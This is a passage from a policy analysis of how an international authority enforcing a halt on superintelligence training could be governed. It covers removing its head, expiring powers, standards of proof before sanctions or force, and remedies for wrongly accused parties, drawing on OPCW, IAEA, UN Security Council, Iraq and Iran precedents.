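| Rule for dismissal | Votes needed in April 2002 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of those voting for or against, the OPCW's rule | 37 of 55 | Dismissed |
| More than half of all members, the rule for the International Criminal Court's prosecutor | 73 of 145 | Stays |
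| Two-thirds of all members | 97 of 145 | Stays |
| Agreement of the United States and China, as in the MIRI draft | Both | Stays |

A very high threshold for dismissal would protect bad heads as well as good ones. Khan would have kept his post by two votes if removal had required two-thirds of all members, or 84 votes. If judges have already found grave misconduct, the votes of more than half of all members seem enough to remove the head.

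On a council of two, even a good panel would achieve little if either member could block the removal. The founders could instead require that a finding of grave misconduct remove the Director-General unless both members vote against removal. They could also choose the panel's members in advance, from countries without a seat on the Council, so that neither power could pick judges for a particular case.

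### One longer term, and suspension during a review

A single term of six or seven years would free the head from the pressure of seeking reappointment. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor serves nine years and cannot be re-elected. Under such a rule, ElBaradei would not have been up for reappointment in 2005, when the United States opposed him. But states would have to keep a poor appointee for longer, since they could no longer correct the mistake by declining a second term. A single term is therefore safe only if states have a workable procedure for removing the head.

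A Director-General accused of selling secrets should not have access to them during the investigation. Suspension solves this, but a long suspension can have the same effect as a dismissal. Bustani waited nearly fifteen months from his dismissal to the judgment. If the OPCW had suspended him for that long instead, the United States would still have been rid of him in the months before the Iraq war.

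The charter could limit a suspension to 60 days, with pay, and reinstate the Director-General automatically if the panel had not ruled by then. Meanwhile, a deputy who was not from the accusing state or a close ally could run the authority, without the power to cancel inspections already under way. The charter could also bar members from appointing a permanent successor until the panel had ruled, so that a Director-General who won would still have a job to return to.

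Some dangerous conduct would not count as misconduct. A Director-General who sincerely believed that catastrophe was close might use the MIRI draft's emergency power to tighten the limits for thirty days, then issue a slightly different order when the first expired. The draft does not expressly forbid this, although either Council member could veto each order. Dismissal would be the wrong remedy for an honest judgement, and the threat of it might make the next head too cautious in a real emergency. The founders could instead forbid a second emergency order on the same evidence unless the Council approved it.

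## Should its powers expire unless they are renewed?

The thirty-day limit on emergency orders is a sunset clause, a rule that ends a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. The founders of an AI authority could apply one to a single power, such as interviewing researchers, or to the whole organisation. Officials who wanted to keep the power would have to explain every few years why they still needed it. But a government with something to hide could end the monitoring just by refusing to renew it, as Russia has done to three UN monitoring bodies since 2017.

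US officials collected phone records in bulk under a business records law that had an expiry date. Congress renewed the law several times while the collection was secret. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the collection in 2013, and Congress ended it when the law next came up for renewal, in June 2015. The expiry date gave opponents a vote they would otherwise have had to fight for, but it achieved little until the public knew how officials were using the law. An AI authority that worked mostly in secret would have to tell the states voting on renewal how often it had used each power and what it had found.

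### What the MIRI draft makes permanent

Under Article XV, the MIRI draft has unlimited duration, but Scher and colleagues do not intend the halt to be permanent. They suggest it could end once alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, had a record of several years of solving problems in their field, and experts agreed that the methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to continue development. Article XV does not include these conditions, so the halt would end when both Council members agreed to end it or the agreement collapsed.

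The draft provides for a review conference every three years, where all the parties can discuss how well the agreement is working. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties hold one every five years, and they think AI may need them more often than every three years. The nuclear conferences work by consensus, and the treaty stayed in force unchanged when those of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document. No government can close an authority down by blocking agreement at a review conference, but the conference also puts little pressure on a Council that prefers to ignore it.

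The Director-General's emergency orders, by contrast, lapse after thirty days unless both Council members approve them. An order can change the training thresholds, the research limits, and the size of cluster that needs monitoring.

Suppose a leaked paper shows how to train a model with a tenth of the usual compute. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could then match a model at the draft's training limit in about ten weeks instead of two years. The Director-General cuts the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to two, so thousands of universities and small companies have to declare their machines. If China refuses to confirm the change, the limit returns to 16 chips on the 31st day, even though the leaked method still works.

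The founders could reverse this rule, so that an order stayed in force until both Council members agreed to cancel it. But the Director-General and one friendly government could then rewrite the limits for the whole world. As a compromise, an order could last up to six months with one Council member's support, and longer only with both members' approval. Six months should be long enough to test whether the leaked method is as good as it looks.

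### How one veto can end a mandate or preserve it

A single veto can end a mandate that expires unless members renew it, or preserve one that continues until members revoke it. The UN Security Council has used both kinds of mandate. Its resolutions need nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them.

In August 2015 the Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW, to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed some attacks on the Syrian government, Russia's ally. Russia rejected the findings and argued that the investigation needed substantial reform, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*.

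On 24 October 2017 Russia vetoed a one-year renewal of the Joint Investigative Mechanism's mandate. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* records that eleven members voted for the renewal, Russia and Bolivia voted against, and China and Kazakhstan abstained. Russia vetoed another renewal on 16 November. The next day, the last of the mandate, it vetoed a 30-day extension proposed by Japan, according to *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel investigating chemical weapons* (2017). Russia may have had fair complaints about the team's methods, but the extension would have given members a month to address them. The following June, the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto, voted for a replacement.

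The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them, which began work in 2009, needed a new mandate every year. Russia vetoed the renewal on 28 March 2024, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining. The panel's mandate ran out at the end of April, while the sanctions stayed in force. Lederer (2024) reported that Western governments accused Russia of protecting its own purchases of North Korean weapons.

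In the negotiations before the vote, Russia had proposed that the sanctions should also lapse unless the Council renewed them every year, according to Security Council Report (2024), an organisation that follows the Council's work. Most members opposed this clause, which would have let Russia end the sanctions by vetoing a renewal. Otherwise, Russia would need nine votes to lift them, and the United States, Britain or France could still veto the decision.

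### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for an end to UN sanctions. A permanent member of the Security Council might have vetoed new sanctions if Iran cheated, so the negotiators made the return of the old ones the default. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, let any state in the deal notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. Otherwise, the sanctions returned automatically.

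*UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) calls this "snapback" a reverse veto, because any permanent member could block the resolution needed to keep the sanctions lifted. The snapback was itself due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025, 51 days before that date. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). They probably moved faster because the power was close to expiring.

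The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that a draft to keep the sanctions lifted won 4 votes on 19 September, with 9 against and 2 abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese draft to keep them lifted for six more months failed by the same vote. Neither draft came close to the nine votes needed to pass, so nobody needed to use the reverse veto. According to the three European governments, the sanctions returned on 28 September.

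Iran, Russia and China say that the UN sanctions on Iran did not return, and that they ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," Russia's representative told the Security Council, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

Their best argument concerns procedure. Under the nuclear deal, which is annexed to the resolution, a dispute goes to a joint commission, then to foreign ministers, then to an advisory board, and then back to the commission before anyone complains to the Council. Sedehi says these steps take up to 50 days. The Europeans began the process in 2020, but the commission never met to consider the complaint. Sedehi also points out that the Europeans had used the same argument against Iran when it cut back its own commitments without completing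 the steps.

The United Kingdom answered that the resolution requires only a notification from a state that believes Iran is in serious breach. The snapback paragraph supports this reading, since it mentions only the notification and the 30 days. Iran and its supporters also argue that the Europeans broke their promises under the deal and so lost the right to use the snapback. Sedehi notes that international judges have generally been wary of that kind of argument. But no court has ruled on this snapback, and two permanent members act as if it never happened.

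An earlier attempt had also run into a dispute over who could use the mechanism. When the United States tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020, nearly every other Council member replied that the country had lost that right by leaving the deal in 2018, according to a memo in Just Security (2020).

Even if the snapback was valid, it restored the sanctions more successfully than the means of enforcing them. The committee that oversees the sanctions decides by consensus, so Russia and China can stop it from adding a company to the list or examining a violation. The UN Secretary-General proposed members for a panel of experts, but the Council's members never approved them. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, while 11 members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal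 for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Because the sanctions returned by default but the panel still needed votes, an AI agreement with a snapback would have to restore the inspectors and their budget automatically, along with the rules.

### Which powers should expire, and who should renew them

Russia could shut down the whole Syrian investigation because its entire mandate expired at once. An AI authority would be safer if only some of its powers expired. The chip register, the meters and the limits on training could continue indefinitely. The powers that intrude most on individuals, such as interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment and placing auditors in their workplaces, could expire after five years unless renewed. Harack and colleagues thought better technical checks could take about that long to develop, so the renewal vote would be a sensible time to ask which interviews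 were still necessary. If the vote failed, inspectors would still count chips, but they would have great difficulty enforcing a research ban.

Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, either the United States or China could end these powers by refusing to renew them. A council of fifteen without vetoes, the size in MIRI's earlier treaty, could renew them by a supermajority instead. The Security Council also has fifteen members, so its votes give a rough idea of how that might work:

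| Renewal vote | For | Against | Abstained | Result with vetoes | Two-thirds rule (10 votes) | Three-quarters rule (12 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria investigators, October 2017 | 11 | 2 | 2 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| North Korea experts, March 2024 | 13 | 1 | 1 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Iran experts, September 2026 | 11 | 2 | 2 | Fails | Passes | Fails |

A two-thirds rule would have saved all three bodies and still let six governments with doubts block a renewal. Some members might have voted differently if they had not expected a veto, so the comparison is only approximate.

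The great powers might refuse to join without a veto over renewal. Russia may have accepted the Syrian investigation in 2015 partly because it knew it could end it later. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent, because none of the five nuclear powers had a veto over its extension. After the treaty's first 25 years, a majority of its members had to choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for fixed periods, and could not let it lapse. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, so states without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to make later renewals depend on progress towards disarmament.

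A power could narrow automatically after a failed renewal vote instead of expiring at once. For example, if the Council did not renew the power to interview any AI researcher, inspectors could for another year interview only people connected with a particular suspected project. After a second failed vote, they could interview only volunteers. Governments that disliked a practice could limit it without abolishing it, and its supporters would have time to negotiate. Opponents could still reduce the power to voluntary interviews by blocking two renewals in a row.

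Compute thresholds have to fall as algorithms improve, so they need to tighten by default instead of expiring. The charter could divide the training limit by three every year unless the Council voted to stop the reduction. A government that wanted looser limits would then have to win a vote instead of withholding its consent. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, the limit would reach 10^22, the draft's reporting threshold, in a little over four years. That would be needlessly strict if the research ban had slowed the improvement of algorithms, so the size of the reduction should depend on the progress the Technical Body measures in its tests of new models.

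### Could a state wait out the halt?

If the ban on large training runs were itself due to expire, governments could prepare for that date. A state that wanted superintelligence could obey every rule for five years while it built power stations and trained engineers, then start a huge run as soon as the ban ended. Its rivals would expect this and do the same, so the race might resume faster than before. Critics of the Iran deal made a similar complaint about its main limits on uranium enrichment, which were due to end after 10 to 15 years.

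Scher and colleagues think that even a five-year pause might be substantially less dangerous than the present race, but that it might not be long enough to solve alignment. They prefer an agreement that allows a long halt, which leaders can shorten if alignment turns out to be easier. This would leave states no fixed end date to wait for. They suggest ending the halt when certain conditions are met, which would also give governments that want advanced AI a reason to fund alignment research.

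The ban would remain in place after the powers to interview people and audit workplaces expired, but a state might still postpone secret research until then. A snapback clause could discourage this by restoring the interview power for six months if a member produced credible evidence of a secret project, unless two-thirds of the Council voted against it. The charter would have to specify who could trigger the snapback and who would settle a dispute about its validity. Otherwise, members might argue about whether the power existed, as states have over Iran.

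Somebody must also judge whether AI developers have met the conditions for ending the halt. Under the MIRI draft, a Council member that was behind in AI could keep the halt going long after most experts thought it safe to end, and everyone else would lose whatever benefits more capable AI could bring. The founders could ask an independent scientific panel to report to each review conference. Once the panel found that developers had met the conditions, the halt would end within a year unless two-thirds of the Council voted to keep it. On a council of two, either government could then end the halt by itself, so this rule too would need a larger council.

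## What should be proved before a state is declared in breach?

A clause that restores interviews when a member has "credible evidence" of a secret project depends on what counts as credible. The MIRI draft also requires credible evidence before one state sabotages or bombs another's data centres, but it does not define the phrase. The draft sets no standard of proof for the Executive Council's rulings that a state has broken the agreement.

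### Who decides what

Declaring a state in breach and acting on it takes four steps: noticing an anomaly, establishing the facts, ruling on whether they amount to a breach, and choosing a response.

| Decision | IAEA | OPCW, for chemical attacks in Syria | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing an anomaly | Inspectors | Staff and member states | Technical Body, governments and whistleblowers |
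| Establishing the facts | Staff, who report through the Director General | Fact-Finding Mission, then the Investigation and Identification Team | Technical Body, if the Council asks |
| Finding a breach | Board of Governors | Executive Council and conference of members | Executive Council |
| Choosing a response | Board, then the UN Security Council | Conference of members, then the UN Security Council | Executive Council, or any single party for Protective Actions |

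Under the standard inspection agreement, the IAEA's Board can act if it finds either that a state has diverted uranium to weapons or that the agency cannot verify that it has not. The second is much easier to prove, because a state's refusal to answer questions may be enough.

At the OPCW, the Fact-Finding Mission establishes whether an attacker used chemical weapons. The Investigation and Identification Team, which members created in 2018, then tries to identify the attacker. To name a particular force, the team needs "reasonable grounds to believe" that it was responsible. This standard, which UN commissions of inquiry also use, requires enough reliable evidence to persuade a careful person, but the evidence does not have to rule out every other explanation. The standard is weaker than the "balance of probabilities" used in civil courts, which means more likely than not, and far weaker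 than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

In April 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Syria had refused to cooperate, so applying a criminal court's standard of proof might have rewarded it for keeping investigators out. The team stressed that it was not a court and could not make a final finding that Syria had broken the convention. The member states made that decision, and in April 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

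Dividing the work this way gives investigators less reason to distort the facts to justify a response they favour. Under the MIRI draft, the Council both decides whether a state is in breach and chooses the penalty, and a state that takes Protective Actions can make all four decisions alone.

### Five days to explain

Suppose Japan suspects that a data centre in Brazil is training a model without reporting it. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, Japan notifies Brazil, the Director-General and the Council. Brazil must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 10 days for a similar request. Scher and colleagues halved that limit because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even 5 days may be too long.

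If Brazil's answer doesn't satisfy Japan, Japan can ask the Council to settle the matter. The Council may tell the Technical Body to collect documents, hold closed technical sessions or order a challenge inspection. It then rules on whether Brazil broke the agreement.

The draft sets no deadline for the Council's ruling and does not require the Council to give reasons. Brazil also has no clear right to see Japan's evidence, because the Council only has to provide the information it considers "appropriate". Scher and colleagues hope that the process will be fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before they use force. But Brazil could answer on time and still wait months for a decision, while Japan grew more worried. Brazil's short deadlines would be more useful if the Council also had to rule within, say, 14 days.

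### The presumption in Article II

Under Article II, the parties must assume that a developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation aimed to create superintelligence, even though the developer may have had a less sinister aim.

Suppose a hospital group in Kenya uses 100 H100 chips to train an openly released medical model further on its own records. At 50 per cent utilisation, the group passes the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of older models after about 23 days. It did not report the run because its engineers thought adapting an existing model did not count. The group has broken the rules and should stop. But the draft also treats it as trying to build something that could destroy humanity, and it is unclear from the text whether the group may prove otherwise.

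The presumption has a sensible purpose. The chips do much the same work whatever their owner intends, and a government caught with a secret training run would claim that it was for medicine. Inspectors can measure the size of a run but not the motive behind it. Scher and colleagues also want to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence by accident, which could happen even with good intentions.

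That last argument is a reason to leave motive out of the rule. The authority could order the hospitals to stop because they had exceeded the limit, just as police can stop a speeding driver without asking where the driver is going. The presumption matters mainly for the harshest responses, since Article XII allows Protective Actions against activities "aimed at" superintelligence. There it does harm, because it lets a state assume what it should have to prove before it bombs a building. The founders could keep the presumption for orders to stop and for extra monitoring, and let the accused rebut it. For sanctions or force, the accuser would have to show from the scale of the run, the methods or the plans that the project was dangerous.

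### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate test gives mostly false alarms when few sites cheat. Suppose that the authority monitors 2,000 data centres, that 2 of them are cheating, and that a test of their chip records catches 95 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest sites. On average, the test would flag 1.9 of the 2 cheats and about 20 of the 1,998 honest sites, so only about 9 per cent of the flagged sites would be guilty.

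The authority then gives the flagged sites a second test, based on how their power use changes over time. It catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest sites. If the two tests' errors are independent, about 1.7 cheats and 1 honest site fail both, so 63 per cent of the sites that fail both are cheats.

| Result | Cheating sites | Honest sites | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
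| Failed the chip-record test | 1.9 | 20 | 9% |
| Failed both tests, if errors are independent | 1.7 | 1 | 63% |
| Failed both tests, if the same fault causes many of the errors | 1.7 | 10 | 15% |

The last row shows what happens if both tests can fail an honest site for the same reason. Old, badly run chips, for example, might leave hours unexplained in the records and also use power in odd patterns. If half of the honest sites that failed the chip-record test also failed the power test for the same reason, ten honest sites would remain under suspicion. The authority would appear to have two pieces of evidence against each site, though the second would add little to the first.

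Requiring a site to fail more than one test also means missing some cheats. In this example, about one cheat in seven passes at least one of the two tests. The authority should therefore not permanently clear a site just because it passed the power test. It could visit the sites that failed both tests and ask the others for better records.

A 9 per cent chance of guilt is enough to justify a letter asking for an explanation, but far too low to justify sanctions. Even when failing both tests raises the chance to 63 per cent, a Council that punished every site that failed both would punish roughly one honest operator for every two cheats.

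### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

The inspectors and the US government reached different conclusions about Iraq partly because they disagreed about what had to be proved. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the nuclear claim. The next month, the UN Security Council declared Iraq in "material breach" of its duty to disarm and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq now had to show that it had no banned weapons.

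Inspectors led by Hans Blix made 731 visits to 411 sites in Iraq before they left in March 2003. They found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but they did find some empty chemical warheads and some missiles that flew farther than the permitted 150 kilometres. Iraq began to destroy the missiles under their supervision. Mohamed ElBaradei's IAEA inspectors reported on 7 March that they had found no evidence of a nuclear programme. They had checked specific American claims, including one that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, but the tubes were more likely for rockets.

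Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, had presented the American case to the Security Council on 5 February, using intercepted calls, satellite pictures and informants' accounts, and had described its contents as facts. His account of mobile laboratories for biological weapons came mainly from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted inventing it. At least one of the other sources he cited was a defector whom American intelligence had already labelled a fabricator. The number of sources made the evidence look stronger than it was, as with the two tests of a badly run data centre.

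Iraq claimed to have destroyed its anthrax and nerve agents in 1991 but could not fully document it. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council that the missing material might still exist, but that nobody should conclude that it did. In March 2003 he estimated that the remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and an American-led search concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

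The inspectors' caution came closer to the truth than Powell's certainty, but inspections that find nothing are not always reassuring. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared sites and missed a large secret nuclear programme. The later inspections were more informative because inspectors could go almost anywhere and test specific accusations. If an AI authority cannot account for some chips, it should likewise say so and ask for more access before anyone treats the gap as proof of a secret project.

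### Iran, June 2025

The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025, after an investigation of about six years. Grossi explained in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites they visited in 2019 and 2020. Iran either did not answer the agency's questions or gave answers that were not technically credible, and it tried to clean up the sites. The agency concluded that the sites were part of a secret nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

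The IAEA Board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), found that Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019 broke its inspection agreement. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. Nineteen members voted for the resolution, China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 members abstained, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

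In a note that the IAEA circulated on 3 June, Iran had argued that the agency relied on forged documents from Israel, that saboteurs had probably contaminated the sites, and that in 2015 the Board had closed the questions about Iran's past activities. Iran also complained that the agency's latest report contained accusations that nobody had put to it before, such as one about cylinders of uranium gas at a site called Varamin.

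The complaint about new accusations is the most troubling, if accurate, because a state should be able to answer a charge before anyone rules on it. But the Board did not need the new charges. Inspectors had collected the particles themselves, so that evidence did not depend on Israel's honesty, and Iran had had years to explain them. Sabotage could explain them, but Iran raised it late and said it was still gathering supporting documents.

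The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. The agency's report of 31 May had found "no credible indications" of an ongoing secret programme to build one, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, had told senators in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, according to Michigan Public (2025). But Iran held more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. During the war, Gabbard wrote that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to, Ynetnews reported.

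Israel attacked the day after the vote. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could otherwise produce a nuclear weapon "in a very short time", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*. As the strikes began, the Israeli military released an intelligence report in which it cited the agency's report of 31 May and argued that Iran was nearing a "point of no return", according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). Days later Grossi told CNN that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, according to *IAEA Chief Admits No Evidence of Iranian Nuclear Weapons* (2025). Okaz, a Saudi newspaper, reported that he also called military action a political decision unrelated to the agency's reports.

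The timing doesn't show that the vote caused the attack, since a country can hardly prepare a large air campaign in a day. But Israel used the agency's work to support a claim that the agency had not made. An AI authority could make this harder by publishing a plain statement with each finding of what its staff had not established. For instance, if it ruled that a state had hidden 1,000 chips, it would add that it had no evidence of what the chips had computed.

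The strikes also made the facts harder to establish. Inspectors had last checked the enriched uranium a few days before the attack, according to the IAEA. A year later they still had not been able to check it again, and the Board complained about this in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Estimates of the damage also conflicted. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* describes a classified American assessment that the bombing had set Iran back perhaps a few months, while Gabbard said that Iran would need years to rebuild.

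The bombing of Iran came long before the official referral. The Board did not report Iran to the UN Security Council until 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). By then Russian and Chinese vetoes made new penalties unlikely. A government that expects a finding to have no consequences for fifteen months has less reason to wait for one before using force.

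### Force on "credible evidence"

Scher and colleagues list the strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq among the precedents for Protective Actions. They cite these attacks to show that states have done such things before, without claiming that the attacks worked. They want the threat of force written down so that a government tempted to build superintelligence knows what to expect.

Article XII sets several limits besides the Council's later review. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and it may not be a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. A state should normally try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council first. It must also publish a statement that explains the action's purpose, names the targets and sets the conditions for stopping.

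However, the state that attacks decides for itself whether its evidence is credible, and it need not include any of it in its public statement. It may skip the milder measures in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which could describe almost any suspected superintelligence project. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the article's requirements, and an attacker whose credible evidence turned out to be false could apparently meet them all. If Article XII had covered chemical weapons in 2003, Powell's presentation might well have passed as credible evidence.

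### Stronger proof for graver responses

International judges already ask for more proof when the charge is worse. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. The investigators of chemical attacks in Syria whose mandate Russia ended in 2017 graded their evidence as sufficient, substantial or overwhelming. An AI authority could tie each grade of evidence to a response, using some of the steps that Baker and colleagues suggest for ambiguous findings:

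| Response | What should be proved | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | An anomaly that staff cannot explain | Technical Body |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Specific grounds for suspicion | Council, without a veto for the accused |
| Pause in computing for up to 14 days | Reasonable grounds to believe that a run breaks the limits | Director-General |
| Finding of a breach and extra monitoring | A breach is more likely than not | Council, on facts established by independent experts |
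| Sanctions or surrender of chips | Clear and convincing evidence of a serious breach | Council, by a large majority |
| Sabotage or military force | Near-certainty that a dangerous project is under way and that nothing milder would stop it in time | Council, by a large majority, except in an emergency |

A state might exploit such a scale by committing many small violations, each too doubtful to punish. Baker and colleagues suggest applying part of a penalty in ambiguous cases, so that the penalties add up if such cases recur. That would sometimes punish innocent states, so the penalties should be mild, such as paying for the extra inspections.

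The serious objection is that delay could be fatal. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at 50 per cent utilisation, would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours. In the five days its government is given to explain itself, the data centre could do 21 times as much computing as the limit allows. If that were enough to create a superintelligence, a ruling made after the five days would come too late to prevent it.

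Pausing a declared site largely removes this conflict between speed and accuracy, because the authority can order a pause quickly and reverse it if the suspicion proves wrong. At the $2 per chip-hour that Baker and colleagues use, stopping all 100,000 chips for five days would cost about $24 million. The authority could afford to compensate an innocent owner for that, and nobody would have died. A run slightly over the limit set by Scher and colleagues seldom justifies more than a pause, because they set it below the level they expected to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, and the same data centre would need almost eight months to reach 10^27 FLOP. Better algorithms would shorten the time available.

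A hidden data centre in a state that refuses both a pause and an inspection is much harder to deal with. The refusal would be a breach and a reason for stronger suspicion, but it would not show what the computers were doing. An attack would have to make catastrophe less likely, even if, on MIRI's view of the stakes, a 10 per cent chance that the state was building superintelligence might seem to justify one. Bombing a nuclear power could start a nuclear war. Even if it didn't, the state might expel every inspector and move its remaining chips underground, leaving the authority as ignorant about them as the IAEA became about Iran's uranium.

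An emergency rule could at least require a state that wanted to attack before the Council had ruled to show its intelligence to a standing panel of experts from several countries. The panel would have 48 hours to judge whether the intelligence was genuine and supported the accusation. If the state attacked without asking the panel, or against its advice, other parties would no longer have to refrain from sanctions and reprisals. Governments would hate to reveal their sources, and 48 hours would sometimes be too long. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its own security requires. The rule would mainly help other governments decide whether to support the attacker.

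## Where could people, companies and states challenge its decisions?

An owner whose chips stood idle because of a mistaken suspicion could lose millions of dollars. If the authority refused to pay, probably no court would hear the owner's claim. International organisations usually have immunity, so national judges must dismiss most cases against them without deciding who was right. Some organisations have set up complaints offices as a substitute, and those at the UN, INTERPOL and the World Bank have records long enough to learn from.

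### Why courts turn claimants away

States grant immunity because, without it, a Chinese court could order the AI authority to hand over its evidence about a Chinese data centre, and an American court could forbid an inspection in Nevada. For the same reason, the UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities protects the UN from every kind of lawsuit unless it agrees to be sued. In return, the UN must provide another way to settle private claims.

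The UN has promised to offer another remedy to people who cannot sue it because of its immunity, but it did not do so in Haiti. In October 2010 cholera broke out downstream from a base of UN peacekeepers, who had almost certainly brought the disease with them, and it killed about 10,000 people. Victims asked the UN for compensation, but in 2013 it declined to consider their claims because doing so would mean reviewing its policies. They sued in New York. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the UN kept its immunity even if it had broken that promise. Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, apologised that December and proposed a $400 million programme for Haiti, but governments paid for only a small part of it.

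In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court narrowed the immunity that international organisations have under an American law of 1945. The corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in India, and local fishermen and farmers sued over pollution. The law gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. The court held that this means the immunity governments have today, which doesn't cover their commercial activities. The fishermen and farmers still lost, because lower courts found that their case was not based on anything the corporation had done in the United States. The ruling would be of little use against an AI authority, since inspecting data centres is not commerce and a charter can grant fuller immunity than the 1945 law does.

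European judges have been more inclined to ask what an organisation offers in place of a court. They accept immunity more readily if claimants have "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights, a test quoted in ECBA's *Safeguarding INTERPOL’s Systems* (2026), a report by European defence lawyers. An organisation with a good complaints office is therefore less likely to lose its immunity, which gives even governments with no interest in fairness a reason to fund such an office.

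### The Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida sanctions list

Since 2000 the UN Security Council has kept a list of people and groups linked to Al-Qaida, and later also to Islamic State (ISIL). Every country must freeze their assets and stop them from travelling. Governments propose the names, often based on secret intelligence, and for years a listed person could do little except ask a government for help.

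The UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its anti-terror list in October 2001. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European Union's order freezing his assets, because nobody had shown him the evidence or given him a way to contest it. The court could not remove Kadi from the UN's list, but its ruling meant that European governments might have to disobey either the court or the Security Council. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to review such cases. The first Ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, took on a list of some 500 people, groups and companies, according to Reinl's *UN appoints arbiter for blameless caught on anti-terror watch list*. The UN removed Kadi from the list in October 2012, after she had reviewed his case.

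Anyone on the list may petition the Ombudsperson, who spends at least four months collecting information from governments and then about two more questioning the petitioner, usually in person. The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing now, not whether the original decision was right, so a petitioner who has broken with Al-Qaida can succeed even if the listing was once justified.

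A recommendation to keep a name on the list ends the case. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all fifteen members of the sanctions committee agree to reject it, or a member refers it to the Security Council, where the veto applies. In the office's first decade, nobody used either route to overrule a recommendation. But the process is slow, and one petitioner who came off the list in February 2025 had waited almost 14 months.

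By March 2025 the committee had decided 105 petitions that went through the whole process, granting 72 and refusing 33 (Malanjum, 2025, *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025, adressée à la Présidente du Conseil*). It granted at least one more that June (United Nations, 2025, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*). The success rate has fallen. By August 2018 the committee had granted 57 petitions and refused 17 (United Nations, 2018), so fewer than half of the 31 decided between then and March 2025 succeeded. The people with the best cases may have applied early, but the totals alone can't show whether they did. The granted petitions show that the office can get people off the list, and that many names had stayed there without a good current reason.

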